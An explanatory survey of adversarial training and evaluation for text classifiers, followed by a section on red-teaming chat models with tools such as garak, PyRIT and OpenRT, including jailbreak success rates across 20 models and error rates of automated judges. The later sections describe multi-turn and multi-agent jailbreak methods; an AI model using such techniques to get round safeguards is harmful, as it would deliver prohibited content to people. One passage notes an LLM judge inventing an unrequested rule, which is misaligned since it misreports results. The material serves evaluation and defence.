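Some methods change the numbers that represent a text inside the model instead of searching for substitute words. Training on perturbed embeddings shifts each word's embedding a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss, which needs gradients but no dictionary or similarity model. The shifted embedding may not correspond to any real word, so the model may train on inputs that no attacker could write. With this method, Tamber and colleagues' retriever improved from 57.0 to 58.1 on ordinary tasks and their reranker from 61.5 to 62.2. Certified training aims for a guarantee. Methods from 2019 that Yoo and Qi describe calculate a region containing every text an attacker could make from an approved list of word substitutions, then train the model to give the same answer throughout it. When the calculation succeeds for a text, no attack using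 that list can succeed, but the guarantee doesn't cover misspellings, paraphrases or synonyms missing from the list. A2T offers no guarantee, but it produces texts that people can read and check.

### Texts written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence more fluently than a synonym swap can, but training on the result doesn't always produce a better classifier. Cegin and colleagues compared paraphrases from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with older methods in 267,300 training runs. For most combinations, accuracy did not differ significantly between classifiers trained on the paraphrases and those trained on texts into which BERT had inserted words. The paraphrases were most useful with 5 to 20 original examples per label, improving accuracy by 2% to 11% over BERT's insertions when the researchers updated all of the classifier's parameters. With 30 or more examples, the gain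 shrank to 0.5% to 4%, and BERT's insertions did better more often.

The paraphrases also cost more. Producing 15 versions of each of 100 examples per label cost about $5 with a language model and $0.30 with BERT. All the paraphrases the researchers checked were valid, compared with 95% to 97% of the word insertions and swaps. These results are from 2024, and prices and models have changed since.

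Labels still need checking even when the paraphrases are good. *PromptAug* (2025) used a language model to produce training texts for classifying types of conflict, and traced wrong labels to causes such as humour and ambiguous wording. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes that strict filters leave safe but similar texts, while loose ones let wrong labels through.

Another approach changes the correct answer on purpose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to edit a premise as little as possible so that its relationship to the hypothesis changes to a chosen label, which becomes the new pair's label. Unlike adversarial examples, which teach a model to ignore small, irrelevant changes, these pairs teach it which small changes affect the answer, but both kinds of example need correct labels.

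Language models can also take part in an adversarial loop. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, had GPT-3.5 write instructions for rewriting news articles, such as "Rewrite the following article in a sarcastic and mocking tone". Each of their ten training rounds had four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 sees earlier instructions and how much each one confused the detector, then writes 30 new ones.
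2. It applies each instruction to 30 training articles.
3. The program selects three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning according to GPT-3.5, and differ from each other.
4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the training articles with those instructions, and the detector trains on the rewritten and original articles together.

The program favours instructions that reduce the detector's accuracy to chance. It avoids those that make the detector consistently wrong, because Park and colleagues reasoned that the resulting rewrites would disrupt the content as well as the style.

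The detector's AUC on unaltered political articles rose from 0.936 to 0.946. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one. The test set had only about 155 articles, so the improvement may be due to chance. If every selected instruction is applied to every training article, the ten rounds need more than 27,000 rewrites, including those used to test candidate instructions, for a dataset of 774 articles.

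More recent work suggests that simpler rewriting may be enough for some tasks. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on paraphrases that a language model wrote without feedback from the detector, and this worked somewhat better than searching for harmful shifts in the embeddings. They call both methods adversarial training, although by the distinction used here the paraphrases are augmentation. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that, for detectors of text written jointly by people and AI, paraphrasing the training texts twice helped little more than paraphrasing them once.

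Tamber and colleagues got weak and inconsistent gains in robustness from paraphrases and left them out of their combined training method. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who paraphrase, while Tamber and colleagues tested theirs against misspellings, word swaps and inserted sentences.

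## Testing whether a classifier became more robust

A retrained classifier has become more robust if it fails less often on valid texts from fresh attacks not used in its training, and is still as accurate on unaltered texts. A test that leaves out any of these conditions can make a model look better than it is. The model may resist only one attack. It may do well on saved adversarial texts because they were chosen to fool a different model. It may have learnt to ignore words that matter, which helps it against invalid texts. Measuring accuracy on unaltered texts guards against the extreme case of a classifier that labels every review positive. No attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate is 0%, and if half the reviews are positive, its accuracy under attack is 50%.

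### Two verdicts from one experiment

Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on each LSTM from their 2020 experiment with 3,000 SST-2 reviews. DeepWordBug and Pruthi misspell words, and the other three attacks replace them. Each column of the table is a training method, and the figures are clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Original texts only | DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | TextFooler, 20 epochs |
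|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 77.30% | 76.38% | 73.16% | 61.85% |
| DeepWordBug | 23.46% | 35.07% | 44.74% | 40.09% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 4.78% | 13.42% | 29.63% |
| Pruthi | 59.01% | 57.08% | 58.28% | 52.60% |
| HotFlip | 64.57% | 65.06% | 66.87% | 55.75% |
| BAE | 25.51% | 27.63% | 32.77% | 39.36% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under TextFooler by 27 points. It also helped against DeepWordBug and BAE, which were not used in training. But accuracy fell by about six points under Pruthi and nine under HotFlip, so a developer who tested only with those two would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

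Dividing each figure by the model's clean accuracy and subtracting the result from one gives the attack success rate.

| Attack | Original texts only | DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | TextFooler, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 69.7% | 54.1% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| TextFooler | 97.1% | 93.7% | 81.7% | 52.1% |
| Pruthi | 23.7% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| HotFlip | 16.5% | 14.8% | 8.6% | 9.9% |
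| BAE | 67.0% | 63.8% | 55.2% | 36.4% |

By this measure, training against TextFooler helped against all five attacks. The two measures disagree because the model lost so much clean accuracy. Out of 1,000 reviews, the original model gets 773 right and the Pruthi attack flips 183 of them, which leaves 590. The retrained model gets about 619 right and the attack flips about 93, which leaves 526. The attack flips about half as many reviews for the retrained model, but that model gets about 154 more wrong before the attack begins.

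The lower success rate doesn't prove that the model resists Pruthi better, because the 154 lost reviews may have been borderline cases that were easy to flip. If all of them were among the 183 that Pruthi flipped before, and nothing else about the model had changed, the attack would now flip 29 of 619, or 5%. The actual rate is 15%, so the loss of easy targets could explain the whole improvement. This loss could also explain the improvement against HotFlip, but not the results for TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BAE, where the retrained model gets more reviews right under attack than the original did. Attacking only the reviews that both models classify correctly would show whether the retrained model resists Pruthi and HotFlip better.

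The gains against three attacks therefore look real, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 15 points, which few developers would accept. Training against DeepWordBug for 75 epochs lowered that accuracy by only four points, raised accuracy under four attacks and lowered it by less than a point under Pruthi. The table gives one figure for each combination and doesn't show how much results varied across training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

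### A2T against attacks it had not seen

Yoo and Qi tested their A2T models with four published attacks not used in training. They ran each attack afresh on 1,000 random test texts. The table shows success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, with the A2T attack for comparison.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
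| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

After adversarial training, every attack was much less successful on IMDB. On SNLI, the success rate of A2T, the attack used in training, fell by more than two thirds, while that of PWWS fell by one percentage point. A developer who tested the SNLI model only with A2T would greatly overestimate how much its robustness had improved.

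RoBERTa's results are similar. Across both models, A2T training lowered the success rates of the four unseen attacks in 30 of 32 combinations, but in 13 of those the drop was less than five points. With 1,000 texts, sampling error alone can produce a difference of two to four points. The unseen attacks were also fairly similar to the training attack. All four replace words, and TextFooler takes its substitutes from the same counter-fitted embeddings as A2T. The results don't show how the models would handle misspellings or paraphrases.

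In one case, training with the A2T-MLM variant, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, made BERT more robust to attacks that use this source of substitutes but less robust to two attacks that use other sources. On Yelp, the success rate of the A2T-MLM attack fell from 47.1% to 27.9%, and that of BAE, which also uses BERT's suggestions, fell from 37.8% to 31.3%. TextFooler's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, and PWWS's rose from 67.9% to 72.2%.

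Some of the gains may come from more training data of any kind. On IMDB, A2T training lowered the A2T-MLM attack's success rate against BERT from 76.6% to 61.7%. Adding about the same number of texts from SSMBA, an augmentation method that never attacks the model, lowered it to 59.6%. Like A2T-MLM, SSMBA uses a masked language model, which may have prepared BERT for this attack. Yoo and Qi report no such comparison for the four published attacks, so it is unknown how much of A2T's IMDB gains depends on adversarial examples.

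### Old adversarial texts

Yoo and Qi also collected 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled the original BERT and tested the retrained one on them. Its accuracy was over 70% for IMDB and Yelp, compared with 0% for the original. They describe this as a great improvement, but the fresh attacks on the same models gave very different results.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy on old texts | Success rate of a fresh attack |
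|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0% → 94.0% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 0% → 87.2% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 0% → 83.2% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| Short film reviews, TextFooler | 0% → 57.6% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| SNLI, PWWS | 0% → 39.8% | 98.5% → 97.5% |

On Yelp, the retrained model correctly classifies 87% of the adversarial examples that TextFooler generated against the original model, but a new TextFooler attack succeeds slightly more often than before. The original model scores 0% on the old examples because the set contains only examples it got wrong. A different model scores higher on any fixed set built from one model's mistakes, even if it is no more robust.

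A useful control is a second BERT trained on the same original data from a different random seed. If it got 60% of the old adversarial texts right, the adversarially trained model would have to score well above 60% for the result to count in favour of adversarial training. The old texts are still useful for checking that a known failure hasn't returned, like regression tests in software.

### Clean accuracy and other domains

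A model can also become more accurate on its own test set and less accurate on other datasets. Yoo and Qi therefore tested each model on a second dataset. They used Yelp for the two models trained on film reviews, IMDB for the Yelp model and MNLI for the SNLI model. The table gives the change in accuracy after A2T training, in percentage points.

| Trained on | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other dataset | RoBERTa, same dataset | RoBERTa, other dataset |
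|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +0.52 | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.32 |
| Short film reviews | +0.21 | −2.15 | +0.51 | +0.03 |
| Yelp | +0.34 | +0.93 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| SNLI | −0.13 | +0.45 | −0.40 | +0.22 |

Most of the changes are under half a point, so A2T had little effect on ordinary performance. The largest is a loss of 2.15 points when BERT was trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp. SSMBA and back-translation each lowered BERT's score by about 1.1 points in the same test, so at least part of the loss may be unrelated to attacks.

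On SNLI, the wrong labels probably lowered A2T-MLM's clean accuracy somewhat, and they may also explain why the success rate of its own attack against BERT fell from 77.9% to 37.1%. A model that has learnt to ignore the swap of "man" for "woman" resists attacks that use this swap, even on sentence pairs where it should change the answer.

Invalid texts can also make a better model look worse. RoBERTa had higher clean accuracy than BERT but appeared more vulnerable to the A2T-MLM attack. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa was correctly changing its answer when the attack changed the meaning. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a validity check reversed the order of two models, AutoTrust and KEV. On 50 SST-2 reviews, attacks developed on another model succeeded 75.5% of the time against AutoTrust and 70.2% against KEV. When only texts that passed the check were counted, the rates were 24.5% and 34.0%.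 Fifty reviews are too few to say which model is more robust.

### Does training on better examples help?

TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, produces texts that are more valid, but far fewer of them. Morris and colleagues attacked BERT using 9,595 short film reviews from its training set. TextFooler succeeded on 7,382 of them and TFAdjusted on 825. They then added each attack's successful examples to the original reviews, trained BERT on the result for ten epochs, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

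TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews and TFAdjusted's raised it, but both effects were small. This is consistent with wrong labels causing the drop, but the two sets also differed in size by a factor of nine. Training on 825 random TextFooler examples would have separated the effect of example quality from that of quantity.

When Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 test reviews, they found no significant change in robustness from either set. The results varied widely between seeds and even between epochs of the same run. Earlier, Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training helped, while the paper that introduced the genetic attack had reported no effect. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one.

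The method may also explain the lack of improvement. Both sets of examples came from a single attack on the original model, whereas A2T attacks the current model before each adversarial epoch. Even so, A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate on this dataset by only one point.

### Training on misspellings to resist synonyms

Misspelling attacks run several times faster than synonym attacks, so training on misspellings would save time if it also protected a model against synonyms. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained it for one epoch on original texts and four on adversarial texts from either DeepWordBug, which they call unrealistic, or TextFooler, which they call realistic. They then attacked the models with TextFooler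 and PWWS. The last two columns show accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Original texts | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Original texts | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
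| News stories | Original texts | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

PWWS gives the fairer comparison because neither kind of training used it. Training on misspellings improved robustness to PWWS on every dataset, but only 36% to 56% as much as training on TextFooler's examples did. In their conclusion, Dyrmishi and colleagues give the largest gap between the two methods as 16.94 points, but that is the gap for offensive tweets under PWWS, and under TextFooler it is 24 points. They call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, though accuracy fell by more than three points in one case and almost four in another.

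Models trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings for 20 epochs were still less robust to both synonym attacks than models trained on TextFooler's examples for five. According to the paper, DeepWordBug takes 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler takes 0.7, so producing four times as many misspellings takes about as long. TextFooler was therefore the better choice against synonym attacks even when generation time was roughly equal.

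To explain this, the researchers compared the numbers the model computes for the two kinds of example just before it chooses a label. Both attacks shifted these numbers in similar directions, but TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so DeepWordBug's may have covered only part of the area that synonym attacks can reach.

The terms "realistic" and "unrealistic" are too strong. A spell-checking tool removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's, but such a tool catches spelling errors and misses wrong synonyms. Human raters have found that many of TextFooler's texts change the meaning. The study also did not test against misspellings, which are common in spam. It shows that training on one family of attacks partly protects a classifier against another.

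The pattern differed outside NLP. For detectors of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on impossible traffic records raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as 0%. For malware detectors, unrealistic examples helped little or not at all. Whether these easier-to-produce examples can replace realistic ones therefore has to be tested in each field.

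### A benchmark of defences

Researchers who propose defences often choose their own attacks and limits, which makes the defences hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten existing defences and one of their own under the same conditions and released the code as TextDefender. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word, had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or above, and could change at most 30% of the words in news stories and 10% in IMDB reviews. Its query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text. The table shows part of the results for BERT on news stories.

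| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial examples added to the data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text and combine the results. FreeLB trains on shifted word embeddings, and Li and colleagues' own version, FreeLB++, allows larger shifts. Its accuracy was 20 points higher than FreeLB's under TextFooler but two points lower under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK did best. On IMDB, FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under all three attacks. Adding adversarial examples to the data did well on news stories, but this method has an advantage in such a test because the defender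 must know an attack to generate the examples. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under BERT-Attack only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

Several defences rely on a list of synonyms that an attacker might use. One of them, SAFER, had 46.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack when the defender had the attacker's list, and 31.8% when the defender had a different but overlapping list. With the different list, SAFER and two other defences each lost more than half of their improvement over undefended BERT. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests withhold the attacker's list from the defender.

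They also found a defence that appeared far stronger than it was. SAFER can combine its copies by averaging their scores or by having them vote on the label. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, though clean accuracy was the same. Voting tends to produce scores close to 0% or 100% that don't move when one word changes. TextFooler uses those movements to choose substitutions, so without them it stops, even if a combination of substitutions would flip the label. An attack that needs only the label might find that combination. A fresh attack is therefore a fair test only if it still works as intended against the new defence.

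### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support the view that training on altered text protects a classifier against similar attacks, and protects it less as attacks differ more from those used in training. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, extended TextAttack to test spam filters for text messages. They trained one BERT filter on spam altered in only two ways, with inserted letters or invisible characters, and compared it with a filter trained on all the types of alteration. The table shows the share of altered spam that each filter caught.

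| Alteration | No adversarial training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Reversed text order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Lookalike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness is "class-bounded", because protection was almost complete for visible character changes but left a gap of about 20 points for lookalike letters from other alphabets. The original filter already caught at least 94% of messages with visible changes, which left little room for improvement. Lookalike letters are more informative. Training on other alterations improved the filter's detection of them about two thirds as much as training on all kinds. This is substantial protection against an unseen attack, though one in five altered messages still got through.

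The researchers generated the altered messages before retraining, so these aren't new attacks on the retrained filter. However, the original filter caught most of them, unlike the old texts in the A2T study, which were ones the original model had misclassified.

All the messages in this test were spam, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A small fall in clean accuracy can also hide a large increase in false alarms, the mistake users mind most. On a separate test that included legitimate messages, full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but the share of legitimate messages flagged as spam rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, false alarms rise from about one in 18 flagged messages to one in seven.

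Tamber and colleagues found that training a text-scoring model against one attack gave less protection against attacks that differed more from it. Training against word swaps and shifted embeddings didn't reliably help when an attacker inserted whole sentences. Training on inserted sentences helped against that attack but usually gave less protection against changes to individual words.

*destroR* (2025) reports that Bangla classifiers trained on several families of attack did better than those trained on one, and that training on one attack also made other attacks less effective. The comparison between training methods is useful, but the paper gives no comparable figures for models without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods helped.

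Retraining without adversarial examples can also change robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) used TextFooler and A2T to attack models before and after adapting them to new tasks. Attack success rates often rose even when accuracy improved. For GPT-2 on hate speech, accuracy rose by 3.67% and the average attack success rate by 20.4%. Higher clean accuracy is therefore not evidence of robustness, and a robustness comparison needs a control model with the same amount of ordinary training.

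### A test protocol

These studies suggest the following test for a retrained classifier.

1. Before training, choose the test texts and set aside several attacks that training will not use. Include at least one from a different family, such as misspellings if the training attack swaps synonyms.
2. Train three versions of the model: one on the original texts, one on the originals plus an equal number of extra texts from ordinary augmentation, and one with adversarial training. Give them the same number of epochs and use about five random seeds for each.
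3. Measure clean accuracy on the test texts and on a dataset from another source. Count each kind of mistake separately, especially false alarms.
4. Run every attack afresh on every model with the same constraints and query limit. Include the training attack as a reference. Use about 1,000 texts, because smaller samples will miss all but large differences.
5. Report accuracy under attack on all the texts, and the success rate on texts that all the models classify correctly before the attack.
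6. If the new model's scores barely respond to single changes, add a label-only attack or attack the scores before the model combines them.
7. Have people check at least 100 successful examples from each model and attack, and recalculate the results using only the valid share.
8. Compare the differences with their confidence intervals and with the spread between random seeds.

The table shows how to read the results. "Fewer" and "more" mean a difference larger than the sampling error and the variation between seeds.

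| Verdict | Valid failures under the training attack | Valid failures under other attacks | Unaltered texts | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Fewer | Fewer than in both comparison models, across several families | No more mistakes | A2T on IMDB, but tested only with word swaps and without the augmented model |
| Improved narrowly | Fewer | About the same | No more mistakes | A2T on SNLI |
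| Shifted | Fewer | More under at least one attack, or no clear change | More mistakes, if other attacks show no increase | A2T-MLM on Yelp |
| Unchanged | About the same | About the same | About the same | BERT with added TextFooler or TFAdjusted examples |

None of the examples meets every condition in the protocol, particularly the human check of the altered texts. If a confidence interval includes both no change and a useful improvement, the result is undecided, and the developer needs more test texts or training runs before calling the model unchanged.

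## Auditing chat models and agents

A classifier's failures are easy to count, but a chat model asked for help with a crime may refuse, give a vague warning, supply instructions that don't work or supply ones that do. The auditor has to decide which of these responses count as failures. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale, on which 1 is a refusal, 4 is a reply that contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't do everything the user asked, and 5 is full compliance with the harmful request. For the same replies, an auditor who counts only 5s as failures will report a lower failure rate than one who also counts 4s.

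The same prompt can also produce different replies, because a chat model normally chooses each word at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses the less likely ones. A single harmless reply therefore doesn't show that the next will be harmless.

### From classifier attacks to chat audits

The four components of a classifier attack have counterparts in the newer tools, though the constraints have mostly disappeared.

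| Classifier toolkit | Chat-model tools | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Generator in garak, target in PyRIT, model in OpenRT | It may be a whole application with its own instructions and tools |
| Goal function | Detector in garak, scorer in PyRIT, judge in OpenRT | There is no correct label to compare the output with |
| Transformation | Part of a probe in garak, converter in PyRIT, part of an attack in OpenRT | It can translate, encode or rewrite the whole prompt |
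| Search method | Multi-turn attacks in PyRIT and OpenRT | Another language model often reads each reply and plans the next message |
| Constraints | Limits on turns, queries or cost | The prompt doesn't have to stay close to an original text |

OpenRT's formal definition of an attack places one constraint on the text, a limit on perplexity, which measures how unusual the text is to a language model. The limit matters because a filter could block a prompt whose perplexity is too high.

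Auditors have to check whether it would be wrong for the model to comply with the request, rather than whether an altered prompt keeps its meaning. A helpful answer to a harmless request is not a failure.

### What the tools contain

Garak, the scanner that Derczynski and colleagues introduced, sends prompts from a collection of probes to the target model and passes the replies to detectors. Its term for the target is "generator", because the target generates the replies. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) uses the word for the part that writes the prompts, which in garak's terms is the probe. Most of garak's attacks are fixed sets of prompts, so scans are easy to repeat, but the prompts don't adapt to the target. Garak's report lists every prompt, reply and verdict.

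PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, provides components for building attacks. A target connects it to a model or application, converters rewrite prompts, and scorers rate the replies with a yes or no, a category or a position on a scale. In a multi-turn attack, one language model writes messages aimed at a goal set by the tester. After each reply, another model judges whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. This loop resembles a search-based attack on a classifier, but the attacking model uses the wording of each reply instead of a probability.

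Promptfoo users specify the models and test cases in a configuration file. Plugins can generate attack prompts, and the tool grades the replies automatically. A team can rerun the same file after each change to its application to catch old failures that have returned.

OpenRT, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has separate components for the target model, the dataset of harmful requests, the attack, the judge and the evaluator, which turns the judge's verdicts into statistics. A central program runs many attacks in parallel. Testers can change only the judge to measure how much a result depends on it. One kind of judge looks for keywords, and the other uses a language model.

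*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) recommends garak to teams that want broad, ready-made tests for many applications, and PyRIT to teams that write their own. It compared garak 0.9 with an early development version of PyRIT. By March 2026 researchers were using garak 0.13.2, so the details of the comparison are out of date, but garak still emphasizes ready-made tests and PyRIT custom ones.

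All of these tools require the tester to choose and configure the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for the security company Dreadnode, built an agent that does this from a description in plain English, using more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to change a prompt and 130 scorers. They report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout and say the agent reduced weeks of work to hours. Both are a vendor's claims about its own product. The success rate is also weak evidence of the agent's skill, because Llama Scout was a fairly easy target in OpenRT's tests, where the average attack succeeded on 57% of requests.

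### OpenRT's test of 20 models

Wang and colleagues used their library, OpenRT, to attack 20 chat models, most of them from 2025, with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. OpenRT has 37 attacks, but the results don't include the two that need access to a model's internals. They ran the other 35 on the ten models that accept images, and 26 of those on the ten text-only models.

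The table shows six of the models. The second column gives the published average success rate of all the attacks each model faced. The third gives the average recalculated over the 26 text attacks that every model faced.

| Model | Average, all attacks | Average, 26 text attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4% | 11.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 99.0% |
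| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 33.3% | 34.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 37.6% | 37.6% | 100.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.1% | 55.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 100.0% |

The order of the six models is the same either way, so the different numbers of attacks didn't distort the ranking. The averages are harder to interpret because they depend on which attacks the library contains. Adding ten outdated attacks would lower every model's average without making any model safer. The last column is more relevant to a person who wants a harmful answer, because that person will use whichever attack works. Two multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had success rates of 1.5% and 90.5%, so a tester who had only the first would have thought the model nearly immune.

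The most successful attack overall uses several agents to write attack programs and improve them over many rounds. It succeeded on every request to 18 of the 20 models. Wang and Chen helped invent this attack, so the result is partly a test of their own method. All the figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, and the paper doesn't report its error rates. The researchers counted only replies with a score of 5, which leaves out partial failures.

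They also argue that keeping a model closed gives no tangible protection, because closed and open models were similarly vulnerable. Their data only partly support this, since the four lowest averages belong to closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those models may have scored lower because of better safety training rather than because they are closed.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge can flag a harmless reply (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags.

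*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority label counted as correct. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained to judge replies. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short instruction to grade the reply. The counts and the last column in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

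| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The measured success rate for the same replies therefore ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Larger judges would probably do better than these three chat models, and Gao didn't adjust the instructions to suit them. The comparison also favours the HarmBench classifier, because its developers built this set of replies to validate it.

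False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a well-defended model gives 20 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, a true failure rate of 2%. The HarmBench classifier flagged 52 of the 326 harmless replies in Gao's data, or 16%. If it made mistakes at the same rates here, it would catch 19 of the 20 harmful replies and also flag about 157 of the 980 harmless ones. The audit would report a failure rate of 17.6%, but only about one in nine of the 176 flagged replies would be harmful. If the developer then halved the true failure rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to about 16.8%, so the improvement would be easy to miss.

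Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier on the original 596 replies, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But the correction doesn't account for missed failures, so it lowers Phi-3.5-mini's estimate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate. On the well-defended model, it gives 14.7% instead of 2%. Precision depends on how many of the replies are harmful, so a figure measured on one model doesn't apply to a much safer one.

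A better correction uses both of the judge's error rates. Let a be the true failure rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags. The expected reported rate r is

r = t × a + f × (1 − a),

which rearranges to

a = (r − f) / (t − f).

With r = 0.176, t = 0.974 and f = 0.16, the formula gives the correct 2%. But when failures are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor took f to be 0.15, the estimate would rise to about 3.2%. Reading all 176 flagged replies would be a safer way to find the real failures among them, and reading a random sample of the unflagged replies would give a rough estimate of how many the judge missed.

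Whether a judge's false positives or its missed failures are worse depends on what the judge is used for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several older judges. GPT-4 agreed with human labels 88% of the time, one judge flagged 23% of harmless replies, and another missed 74% of the successful attacks. The paper recommends the judge with the fewest false positives, even if this lowers the success rate of every attack. That is sensible for a researcher who doesn't want to exaggerate the power of a new attack, but missed failures matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, that developer would have measured 3% of the replies as harmful when the real figure was 45%.

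### Detection errors in scanners

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared the judges built into four scanners. Besides garak and PyRIT, they tested Giskard, which tailors its tests to a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure and malicious code. They ran the scanners on four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Every scanner made substantial errors. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37% of the successful attacks.

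Rule-based detectors failed for simple reasons. One treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including a reply that offered to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon that the rule expected. Language-model judges made less predictable mistakes. When a reply contained a refusal followed by a harmful answer, one judge identified the harmful part but labelled the whole reply safe because it contained a refusal. Another counted a plain refusal as a failure because the scanner had invented a rule that the reply must tell users how to report problems.

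The researchers ranked PyRIT's judges as the most reliable, but that ranking is uncertain. They report error margins as small as 0.01% and 0.03% for PyRIT, which are hard to reconcile with a sample of about a thousand labelled replies. Some of these margins may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case PyRIT's lead over Giskard could disappear.

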